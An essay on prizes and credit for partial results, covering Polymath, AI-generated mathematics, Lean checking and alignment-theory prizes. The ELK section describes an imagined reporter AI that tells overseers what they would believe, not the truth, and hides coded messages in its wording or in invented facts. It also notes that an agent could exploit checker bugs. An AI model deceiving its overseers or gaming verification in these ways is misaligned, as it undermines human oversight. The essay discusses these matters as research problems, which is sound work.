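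It is unclear whether anyone paid Tao the $500. Despite its title, the AMS post *That Time Terence Tao Won $500 From Paul Erdős* (2015) contains only a hope that Erdős had left some cash behind. When a reporter asked Tao whether he would accept the money, he avoided the question and said that winners usually framed Erdős's cheques.

If $1 million had been at stake, a judge would have found it hard to decide who should receive it. Tao had proved the theorem, but he had worked out part of the argument in a public discussion with dozens of other people, and Stroinski had supplied a crucial hint in a single comment. The dated comments would at least have shown the judge who suggested what. Clause 8b of the Millennium rules would let the institute share the award with people who had published crucial insights, but somebody would first have to decide which people "D.H.J. Polymath" stood for.

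### Credit and careers

Most participants in Polymath8 say they joined because the problem was exciting and they wanted to understand Zhang's proof. They could also get recognition immediately. Gergely Harcos, an established mathematician in Budapest, says that some colleagues advised him not to put much effort into a paper under a pseudonym, but that his part in it got far more attention than his other work. This supports Heesen's argument that people will share small discoveries if each one earns credit immediately. The credit here was informal, which was easiest to accept for people who already had permanent jobs.

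Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, knew that his work on the project might not count towards it. He was happy for D.H.J. Polymath to have all the credit, but he considered himself a co-author of the second phase and wanted to take ownership of his part. Maynard, who had no permanent position either, knew that hiring committees might give him little credit. He accepted this partly because the project was closely associated with his earlier work, published under his own name.

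Nielsen and Maynard both joined and enjoyed it. The junior researchers who decided they couldn't justify taking part didn't write recollections, so these accounts probably understate the problem.

In 2017 a supervisor wrote on the polymath blog that he was hesitant to encourage a PhD student to join a project. He said that two people had recently posted a paper with the same title as an open project, and that nobody else in the discussion had received credit. Tao replied that this was unfortunate, but that a public discussion with dated comments protects people better than a conversation at a workshop. He added that experts who follow a project recognise its contributors informally. This recognition helps a student whose future employer is one of those experts.

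Participants also have to be wrong in public. Colleagues told Nielsen they were impressed with his "bravery", and Harcos posted several proofs of a claim that turned out to be false. Both thought it was worth it. Maynard thinks his half-formed ideas were probably more useful than finished ones would have been a few days later.

According to Banerjee and colleagues, the Polymath wiki began publishing details of individual contributions and grants after the first project. *OpenML* (2014) describes how participants put themselves forward as authors if they had made important scientific contributions, or for the acknowledgements if they had made smaller ones. This seems to have worked among people who largely knew one another and had no money to divide. If each author had received a share of a large prize, more people would have considered their contributions important enough for authorship.

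### Why many projects faded

Polymath4 looked for a fast way to find large primes without relying on chance. It did not beat the best known method, but it led to a modest partial result that three participants published under their own names. Other projects began with plenty of activity and then ran into obstacles nobody could overcome. As people lost interest, there was too little discussion for the projects to continue.

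Tao said in *Strength in numbers* (2014) that projects requiring "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful. Projects went better when many mathematicians cared about the problem and could divide it into independent parts, many of which were within reach of known techniques. Polymath8 had all these advantages, and people could also see the bound falling. Andrew Sutherland, who worked on the patterns, adds that Tao was an extremely capable leader.

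That kind of leadership takes a lot of time. Tao set aside a long research project for Polymath8, and running the first phase took several months. Emmanuel Kowalski, another participant, found it difficult to follow a free-for-all discussion for more than a few days. He checked the entire first paper line by line because he felt responsible for it as a named participant. He warns that a similarly long paper without a strong guiding hand could have serious errors, since its authors might not fully understand one another's sections.

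### Would prize money have helped?

Nobody has run a Polymath project with a large cash prize. The $500 prize for the discrepancy problem did not stop people from sharing their ideas or keep the project going, but it was too small for us to infer much about the effect of larger ones.

Polymath8 seems the easiest project to pay by results, but paying for each reduction in the bound would have left out the most important step, Zhang's original bound. Suppose a sponsor had offered $1,000 for every 10 percent fall, counting a larger fall as several successive 10 percent falls. The fall from 70 million to 246 would have earned about $119,000. At least $85,000 would have gone to work done in June 2013, when improvements were easiest to find. Maynard would have received $19,000 for his new method. Zhang would have received nothing, because there was no earlier bound for him to reduce.

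The sponsor would also have had to decide whom to pay. In the production line, the last group turned everyone else's improvements into a new record. If the money had gone to whoever posted the record, the other groups would have had a reason to keep their improvements private until they could calculate the record themselves. That could have destroyed the division of labour that made the project so fast.

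A sponsor could do more good by paying for work that earns little credit, such as keeping the wiki up to date, checking the paper and running the discussion. It could also pay a junior researcher's salary for six months, so that they could join a project without giving up paid time. Neither kind of payment would give anyone a reason to withhold a result. But money would not have saved a project that lacked the new idea it needed, unless it attracted somebody who had one.

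### Later collaborations

Some later projects gave people more formal credit. In December 2017, Apoorva Khare's question about measuring lengths in groups, a basic kind of algebraic structure, came up on Tao's blog, and readers solved it together within about a week. The polymath blog calls this an unplanned project, Polymath14. The paper lists six authors by name, including Pace Nielsen and Siddhartha Gadgil. Gadgil had used a computer to find a proof of a special case, and the group then studied and generalised that proof.

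Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to study simple laws of algebra such as *x* ∗ *y* = *y* ∗ *x*, where ∗ can be any rule for combining two things. There are 4,694 such laws that use ∗ at most four times, up to renaming the letters and swapping the two sides. The participants wanted to know, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first law implies the second. They finished in April 2025, with every answer checked in Lean.

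Lean allowed the organizers to accept proofs from strangers without having to trust them. The project's software recorded who had submitted what, and the final paper lists its authors by name and describes each person's role. This gives junior researchers something to show a hiring committee. The record would still be a poor basis for dividing money, because automated tools could settle huge numbers of the questions at once while a few took people months. Paying for each answer would have given most of the money to whoever ran the tools first.

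### Open collaboration since AI began solving problems

AI systems now do much of the work that suited Polymath best. In January 2026 Tao wrote that AI had solved Erdős Problem 728 more or less on its own, after some feedback on a first attempt. He thought this fit a pattern of AI solving Erdős problems with existing methods. Large groups used to have an advantage on problems that existing methods could solve, because somebody in the group would know the right technique.

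People still contributed to Problem 728. The community around Bloom's website had worked out what Erdős probably meant to ask. People also searched for earlier solutions and found similar results that used similar methods. A sponsor who paid only for the proof would not have rewarded this work, but without it nobody could have been sure that the AI had answered the right question or that the answer was new.

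AI is also advancing faster than people can plan collaborations. Gowers (2026) began a blog post in August by addressing anyone who might read it in "the distant future (a month from now, say)". OpenAI had announced another set of solutions a few days earlier.

It is unclear whether mathematicians now share less, but they have more reason to be careful, because OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour about other people's progress. In 2009, someone who posted half an idea on Gowers's blog risked having it completed by one of a few dozen mathematicians, most of whom would have been happy to work together. Today a company could give the same comment to thousands of AI agents and finish the proof before the commenter could develop the idea further. The date on the comment would still show who had the idea first, but this protects the commenter only if the company, the journal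 or the sponsor chooses to credit it.

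## Checking and crediting partial results when AI produces many of them

A step prize costs more than its payout because somebody has to read every claim, including the wrong ones. The sponsor should set aside part of its budget for this reading before deciding how much to pay for each step. Partial results need more of that money than complete solutions do. A referee checking a full proof of the 2n claim in the parcel problem mainly has to decide whether it is right, while one assessing a new measure of disorder must also guess what other people will do with it and how much of it they already know.

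The number of claims used to depend on how long it took a person to write a plausible proof. In 2026, AI systems began producing hundreds of such proofs.

### Paying twice for the same progress

Suppose the record is 5n moves, the sponsor pays $5,000 for each new record, and a team has a proof that 4n moves are enough. The team can weaken its argument to claim a record of 4.9n, then 4.8n, and so on down to 4n, collecting ten payments for one idea. It therefore has a reason to hide its best result until last.

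The sponsor can prevent teams from splitting a result to earn more by putting a value on each bound and paying only the difference between the new record's value and the old one's. If a 5n bound is worth $5,000 and a 4n bound is worth $15,000, a team that moves the record from 5n to 4n gets $10,000, whether in one paper or ten. Splitting the result earns nothing extra and gives a rival time to take the rest of the money, so the team should post its best bound at once. Where no such scale exists, the sponsor can pay each team only for its best entry in each six-month period. A team with two good but unrelated results would then have a reason to save one for later, so the period shouldn't be too long.

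Different teams' results can also overlap. Suppose Team A proves the 2n claim for rows with only three weights, and Team B proves it for rows that start out half sorted. Some rows belong to both groups. The judges value either result alone at $6,000 but the two together at $8,000, so paying each team $6,000 would cost $4,000 too much. If the sponsor pays only for what each result adds to published work, whichever team publishes first gets $6,000 and the other gets $2,000. This rewards early publication, but it is harsh on a team that finishes a day later. For results that arrive in the same judging round, the sponsor could average the two possible orders and pay each team $4,000, a method economists call the Shapley value.

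A result whose value depends on later work is harder to price. The sponsor could pay $2,000 for a new measure of disorder once a referee has checked it, and promise another $8,000 if other people use it to prove something within two years. A team will discount a payment it may never receive, so the first payment should be large enough by itself to make publishing worthwhile. The judges should also ignore uses by the team's friends, since these would be easy to arrange.

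### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as a broad range of new results. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

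The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. One family can include several proofs or consequences of the same idea, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). A sponsor that paid for each manuscript would have paid about twice per family.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of one wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. According to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), the model had used +1 where the paper's conventions required −1, so a count that had to be zero for the proof to work was not zero. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts the same day. A sponsor that had paid for everything on the day of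 release would have needed to recover three payments because of one mistake. When one entry depends on another, the judges should accept the underlying entry before they pay for either.

About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Human readers will have to check the roughly 400 papers without code, unless someone writes the code later. Terence Tao has described a change from scarce proofs to abundant ones, which people may not be able to check and understand fast enough.

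On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), an American charity that funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. OpenAI promised $5 million, plus models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million is a mix of money, computing and access to Claude. Mathematicians will send proposals to the foundation, which will pay for workshops, conferences and other work on evaluating AI results and developing standards for reviewing them.

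The $15 million would come to about $21,000 for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, although it will also support other work. By comparison, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. These figures are too different to give an exact ratio, but they suggest that understanding a result can cost far more than generating it.

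The companies are paying for reviews of their own work, which would be a problem if they also chose the reviewers. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, had warned against this in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). After a survey that drew over 600 replies, the group recommended that AI companies pay for people to understand their results, but that existing nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money. A prize sponsor could likewise charge bulk submitters for the cost of reviewing their entries and choose the reviewers itself.

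### A $100 offer from 2007

Old prize offers can attract AI entries too. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 on the website of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), a funder of physics research, to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes. Nobody entered until September 2026, when an AI agent acting for a man named Arkadiy emailed Lisi six sign errors, as Lisi recounts in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* ("clanker" is a rude word for a robot).

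Lisi asked his followers whether to pay, to disqualify the agent because it wasn't a person, or to disqualify it because the errors had entered his notes many years after the contest. He had never set a closing date, said who could enter or specified which version of the notes counted. He paid the $100. A sponsor with hundreds of $5,000 offers should set stricter terms, including an expiry date for every offer.

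Lisi thinks people can no longer compete with AI at finding mathematical errors. If he's right, sponsors can use AI to reduce their reviewing costs. Before paying for the 5n bound, the sponsor could post the proof for 30 days and offer $200 to the first person who finds a fatal mistake. It should require objectors to identify the faulty line and explain the error, and charge a small deposit that they lose if the objection is frivolous. Otherwise the judges may have to read a hundred AI-generated objections in place of the proofs. A lack of objections would be weak evidence that the proof is right, since perhaps nobody checked it.

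Posting the proof before reviewing it also avoids a confidentiality problem. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* that unpublished research needs protection by default and that people with privileged access to it must not exploit it. A referee who pastes a secret proof into a commercial chatbot may be giving it to a company working on the same problem.

### When an attempt costs less than a review

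Suppose the sponsor offers a prize *R* of $5,000 for the 5n bound, and checking each entry takes a specialist several days, at a cost *k* of $2,000. An attempt costs the entrant *c* and has a chance *p* of being correct. The entrant can't tell whether it is. Ignoring rivals, entering is worthwhile when

*p* × *R* > *c*.

The sponsor has to read 1/*p* entries on average to find a correct one, so it spends *k*/*p* on reviews. This exceeds the prize when *p* is less than *k*/*R*, which is 40 percent here.

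Someone whose attempt would take $2,500 worth of time should enter only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. The sponsor then reads an average of at most two entries for each correct proof, at a cost of $4,000.

OpenAI's figures suggest that an AI attempt costs about $200 and succeeds roughly 9 percent of the time, based on 372 families from about 4,000 problems. The $200 may leave out failed attempts, and some of the families are only partial progress. If the success rate is rounded to 10 percent, an entrant competing for a $5,000 prize spends $200 per attempt and wins $500 on average. The sponsor reviews an average of ten entries for each correct proof. At $2,000 per review, that costs $20,000, four times the prize.

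A larger prize makes this worse because it makes less promising entries worth sending. If people enter whenever it pays, the sponsor may have to spend up to *R* × *k*/*c* on reviews for each correct proof. So if a review costs ten times as much as an attempt, reviewing can cost ten times as much as the prize, however large the prize is.

Competition discourages some entries if only the first correct proof wins and entrants can see how many others are waiting. Joining the queue is then worthwhile behind eight other entries but not behind nine. Reading all nine entries would cost $18,000, and there would still be a 39 percent chance that none was correct. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be if everyone uses the same model, since all nine could contain the same mistake.

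The sponsor could ask for a deposit *D* and return it only if the proof is correct. Entering is then worthwhile when

*p* × *R* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

A $200 deposit would stop few of these entries, but one equal to the cost of a review would stop most of them and pay for reviewing those that are still submitted and fail.

| Kind of attempt and rule | Entering pays if the chance of success is above | Most the sponsor should expect to spend on reviews per correct proof |
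|---|---|---|
| Person, $2,500 per attempt | 50 percent | $4,000 |
| AI, $200 per attempt | 4 percent | $50,000 |
| AI, $200 per attempt, with a $200 deposit | 7.7 percent | $23,600 |
| AI, $200 per attempt, with a $2,000 deposit | 31 percent | $2,000 |
| AI, $300 per attempt, with a Lean proof required | 6 percent | $500 |

(The amounts in the last column are what remains after the sponsor keeps the lost deposits.)

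A $2,000 deposit would also keep out a doctoral student with a good proof. The sponsor could waive the deposit for anyone whose work a specialist recommends, or for each person's first entry if it checks identities. The sponsor should apply the same rule to human and AI work, partly because it often can't tell them apart.

The last row of the table shows the case where every entry must include a machine-checked proof. Suppose writing the Lean code raises the cost of an attempt from $200 to $300. Entrants can run the checker themselves and discard the failures. With a 10 percent chance of success, a correct proof costs them $3,000 on average, so the $5,000 prize is still worth trying for. The sponsor receives only proofs that pass, and might spend $500 on each to confirm that it proves the intended statement and to look for earlier work. The expected total cost of the 5n bound, including the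 prize, falls from $25,000 to $5,500.

The requirement is also easier to meet than it used to be. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. The requirement could still exclude work in fields whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean.

With attempts this cheap, the sponsor should try the problem itself before announcing a prize. Ten independent attempts with Lean code would cost $3,000 and have a 65 percent chance of producing the 5n bound. If they all fail, the step is probably harder than the sponsor thought, and the sponsor can set the prize for it accordingly.

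A machine-checked proof helps much less when the prize is for "useful lemmas". An AI system might produce 500 lemmas about sorting parcels, all with valid Lean proofs. If it costs $500 to judge whether each one matters, reviewing them all would cost $250,000. The sponsor should instead make entrants choose their best one or two results and explain on one page how others could use them. The judges can then read only the most promising proofs in full.

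### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean verifies that a statement written in its language follows from the accepted axioms and definitions, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one the sponsor promised to pay for.

Xena illustrates the difficulty with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version in Lean, so a sponsor who paid only for a proof would lose nothing. But if the sponsor also paid for a disproof, someone could collect the money by setting all three variables to 0. A faulty definition can also make a claim too easy to prove. If the sponsor of the parcel prize defined a "move" so loosely that it allowed any rearrangement, any row could be sorted in one move, and Lean would accept a very short proof of the 2n claim.

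Sometimes the code proves less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper, for instance, has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A sponsor that paid whenever a paper had working Lean code would have paid for the conjecture without having a machine-checked proof of it.

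The best defence is for the sponsor to write the formal statement itself, publish it before the contest starts and invite people to look for mistakes in it. This takes little work for the parcel problem but can take a lot in other fields. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, needed over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

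Running the check can also be a problem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A sponsor should limit the computing an entry may need, or charge for anything above the limit.

The checking program can also contain bugs. In 2026 people used AI to find several in Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. In response, Lean now comes with four more checkers, so users can test a proof on all of them (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Researchers wrote one of these in Lean, with AI doing most of the work, and proved that it is consistent. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Someone might ask when prize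 money is at stake, so a sponsor should use several checkers. This adds little to the cost and makes a wrong statement a much bigger worry than a faulty checker.

Checking a result in Lean also doesn't show whether it matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses correctness and significance separately in its collection of open problems for AI systems. To keep evaluation manageable, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify. Mathematicians, especially an editorial board, rate how significant the problems are, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A prize sponsor could similarly have its panel rate each step before the contest, so that the panel would have to do this only once, however many entries arrived. But this method excludes steps nobody anticipated.

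### Whom to pay

Suppose a doctoral student asks a commercial AI model to prove the 5n bound, and its proof uses a measure of disorder that another researcher published in 2019. The student, the AI company and that researcher all made the result possible.

The model can't own money or answer for mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, argues that credit and responsibility should stay with people. A prize sponsor also needs someone who will correct errors and return the money if the proof fails. The student fills that role and should therefore receive the step payment. The AI company has already charged for the use of its model. If the company enters the contest itself, it can take the student's place, provided that it names a person who will be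 responsible.

The student may not understand the proof. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 concluded, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that authors must understand their paper and answer for its claims even if a computer has checked it. They also wanted the profession to value turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. The sponsor could split the $5,000, paying $3,000 for the machine-checked proof and $2,000 for an explanation that a specialist can follow. The student could earn both, but if they can't explain the proof, somebody else could earn the $2,000.

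Earlier authors are harder to identify, because a model may use an idea from its training data without naming the source. The Advisory Group recommends that AI companies search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if the model found them independently. A sponsor could require the same search from every entrant and use a separate fund to pay the earlier authors whom entrants cite. If someone points out an obvious source that an entrant left out, the sponsor could take that author's payment from the entrant's prize, which would give entrants a financial reason to search properly.

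Finally, another researcher may have spent a year on the 5n bound and been a week from finishing when the student's proof appeared. The Harvard group thinks that mathematicians should value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when AI results overlap with them, and should care less about who was first when AI can produce the argument easily. Hiring committees can adopt this advice at no cost, but a sponsor that paid everyone who claimed to have been close would soon run out of money, because anyone could read the published proof, have an AI model write a different one and say they had been working on it for months. The sponsor could instead reserve a small payment for people who deposited a dated draft before the winning proof appeared, and have a judge decide whether the draft already contained the main idea.

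## What prizes for AI alignment theory have paid for

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers often disagree about what would count as an answer to its theoretical questions, so a sponsor can't simply promise $1 million for a proof. Sponsors have still awarded more than $400,000 in prizes for work on such questions since 2017, all of it for partial results.

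### The AI Alignment Prize

The first contest began in November 2017 and offered only $5,000 in prize money. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for new ideas about aligning future AI that is smarter than people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and made the final decisions. Entries could be of any length, but authors had to publish them online for the first time during the contest.

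| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The four rounds paid $60,000. (LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced the prize, gives the total as $50,000, but its own figures for the rounds add up to $60,000.)

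Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano tripled the first round's prize money because the entries were much better than they had hoped (*Announcement*, 2018). Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, won $5,000 for a post classifying the ways in which a measure can stop reflecting a goal once somebody optimises for the measure. The post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and he said he would probably not have finished it without the contest.

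Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won the $7,500 first prize in the third round (Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2018) for an essay on her research agenda, which uses the mathematical theory of learning. She thought she would probably have written it much later or not at all without the prize, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything that lacks a substantial theorem. In both cases the prize seems to have served the purpose of a step prize by drawing out ideas that their authors already had.

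Other winners would have published anyway. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper. A reader saw no point in paying for work that was already under way. Christiano replied that he wanted people who do good alignment research to have plenty of money. He also warned that if judges tried to pay only for work that the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had caused their work.

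In the same round, Garrabrant received $4,000 for a group of posts, each of which the organisers called "a small but noticeable step forward". The posts might have won nothing if they had been judged one at a time.

Entries were public, so contestants could learn from one another before the deadline. But a reader of the first announcement pointed out that this rewarded posting late, since late entrants could borrow from earlier entries and leave rivals no time to borrow from theirs. The reader suggested that Christiano promise extra credit for early entries that others built on. The announcements of the later rounds contain no such promise.

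*Announcement* reports that Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling. The table slightly exaggerates the fall, since the third figure counts participants rather than entries and the fourth round allowed only one entry per person. The average payment per entry rose from under $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, so worse odds were not why people left. Slepnev thought novelty had attracted the early entrants and the prize had too little money and prestige to keep them. He expected a purse ten times as large to attract mostly bad entries. He also admitted that it wasn't fun to work on a project that didn't grow.

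Several readers said that the winners had discouraged them from entering. Most of the winners were already working on alignment or had funding that left them time for it. One reader who had considered entering thought it would take a month's work to have a chance. Slepnev concluded that beginners need gradual rewards instead of a high-stakes competition.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC Prize for solving puzzles. In early 2022, ARC ran a much larger contest on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

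The Alignment Research Center introduced the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. Suppose a thief will take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video looks perfect. The AI may have represented the theft somewhere in its calculations to predict the video, but people can't read those calculations directly.

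One approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases: a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the camera misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the training gives an AI no reason to prefer the truth to whatever the questioner thinks is true.

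Solving the problem requires a training method that reliably produces the direct translator. ARC treats this as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible situation where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. When the contest opened, the breaker had won every time.

### How ARC defined a step

The game gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a fairly definite standard for awarding prizes. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had published, whether or not ARC thought it would work. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that ARC had not considered before and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Other contributions, including new counterexamples, could earn amounts in between.

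Each published counterexample made the contest harder for later entrants. When ARC announced the contest, it paid $1,000 to $5,000 to each of four people who had already made proposals, and added the counterexamples that defeated those proposals to its list. If several contestants submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample that new entries would also have to address.

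The table shows how this worked for four proposals.

| Proposal | Why it could still fail | What ARC paid |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more, since honest answers differ between worlds that look the same on camera | The reporter could choose at random among the stories that fit the video | $1,000 for the best versions |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter could hide a code for the second AI in its choice of words | $1,000 |
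| Do the same, but remove differences in wording and require the answers to be consistent | The reporter could hide the code in invented facts that nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon | $5,000 or more |
| Penalise answers that change sharply when the AI's internal state changes slightly | The AI might store facts as sentences, so that inserting "not" changes its state slightly but reverses the honest answer | $20,000 |

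The counterexample in the first row was already on ARC's list. ARC thought that a reporter could almost always hide a code in its wording, so it did not count the second row's counterexample as a real addition either. ARC could break the third proposal only by making a new, more pessimistic assumption about the world. A contestant who foresaw the hidden code and blocked it therefore earned at least five times as much as one who didn't.

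The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won $50,000.

ARC's standard for awarding prizes was less exact than the rules suggest. Some contestants proposed limiting how much of the AI's internal state the reporter could use. The counterexample to these proposals had the same structure as one on ARC's list but wasn't identical to it, and ARC was unsure whether they deserved a prize. ARC also acknowledged that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had doubtless made plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct.

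### Why private entries delayed sharing

Contestants sent their proposals privately to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the center assessed 30 proposals received before 14 January and awarded $70,000 to eight people. ARC planned to release summaries of the proposals and the counterexamples only after the final deadline of 15 February. Until then, a new contestant could spend days on an idea that had already won a prize and for which ARC had already found a counterexample.

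Many contestants had the same idea, and ARC said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. It lists 16 people or teams under the strategy of making the reporter useful to a second AI. If the 15 who were eligible for money each received at least the minimum prize of $5,000, ARC spent at least $75,000 on versions of that strategy. Sam Marks is the only person listed under the strategy in the last row of the table, and his $20,000 was the largest award of the first round.

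If ARC had published the first version and its counterexample in January, later contestants could have started from there, but fewer of them would have won anything. ARC said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. Paying 15 times for one idea may be reasonable if the sponsor wants 15 people to understand why the idea fails, though it is wasteful if the sponsor only wants ideas.

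### What ARC and the contestants gained

ARC said several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, although most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC also hoped to find recruits. Karnofsky's (2022) *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* urged people to enter, partly because ARC feared that suitable candidates were ruling themselves out. Karnofsky was "a bit desperate" to improve ARC's chances of hiring well.

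Holden Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours on ARC's ELK contest, and much of that time felt like leisure to him. His proposals would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He did not think they made substantive progress on alignment, but he felt he had achieved his goal of understanding the ELK report well enough to find fault with its details.

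His proposals would have earned him $500 to $750 an hour. One of the report's authors estimated more cautiously that she would need about 20 hours for an even chance of winning $5,000, an expected $125 an hour. That was much less risky than spending a month on an entry for the AI Alignment Prize. Contestants could test their ideas against the published counterexamples, and ARC offered to tell anyone who emailed a rough outline whether it was likely to qualify.

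The contest also served as a test of ability. A member of ARC's staff said someone with a technical degree but no experience of alignment might suit the field if they could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours. Jacob Hilton, who shared two of the first-round awards, later joined ARC, but he was already an AI researcher at OpenAI, so ARC might have hired him anyway. Another winner had been on LessWrong for only about a month when ARC rewarded one of their earlier proposals. They commented under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award was an incentive to try harder.

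### Two later contests

In 2023 ARC tried a more conventional prize. It offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions that had come up in its research, both about matrices (grids of numbers) with missing entries. Mathematicians could attempt them without knowing anything about alignment. Nobody answered either question, so ARC closed the contest that December and paid $500 for each of three partial contributions, one of which reduced one of the questions to another problem. ARC concluded that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution.

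AI Alignment Awards opened two contests in late 2022. The first was about corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. The second was about goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected to pay most winners between $1,000 and $20,000.

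AI Alignment Awards reported that the contests received 118 entries. Seven won between $5,000 and $16,000, and five more received $1,000. The organisers had been open about the likely amounts, but a headline figure six times the largest payment may make researchers less willing to believe the next one. Before the contests closed, critics objected that students would judge the first round from 500-word essays. Others warned that established machine-learning researchers would distrust large prizes with subjective criteria and judges from a small community.

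### The Corrigibility Research Fund

A researcher can win a prize from the Corrigibility Research Fund without submitting an entry. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (Harms, 2026) promised at least $200,000 for 2026, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI who manages the fund as a volunteer, looks for good work himself and accepts suggestions. He can reward the same work more than once, including in later years, so a partial result can earn more money if it turns out to matter more than it first seemed to.

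In July 2026 Harms gave $27,000 to six researchers, mostly to learn how to run the process, as he explained in the comments. On 30 September he announced another $48,000. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes the winners of both rounds as about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. That comes to around $3,000 per researcher, compared with an average of $16,500 for the eight grants in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*. The largest September prize, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a way to construct goals that accept updates. Harms thought this was perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but he considered none of the year's publications a huge leap.

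Harms's awards were more ad hoc than he wanted and reflected only his opinion, and he asked readers not to take the exact amounts too seriously. The fund's announcement had promised prizes for research done in 2026, but Hudson's paper dates from October 2025. Harms also passed over some of the field's most important thinkers, including Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai, in favour of people who were not yet well known. Armstrong and Dai had both won money from the AI Alignment Prize, which some readers had criticised for rewarding established researchers.

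Harms hopes that such prizes will become regular, predictable and large enough for people to try to win them. The next round, of at least $60,000, is due in mid-December 2026. The July awards can't have motivated the research they rewarded, just as the Paris Academy's award didn't motivate Kummer's, but they may make researchers take the promise of later rounds more seriously.

### Did anyone build on the winning work?

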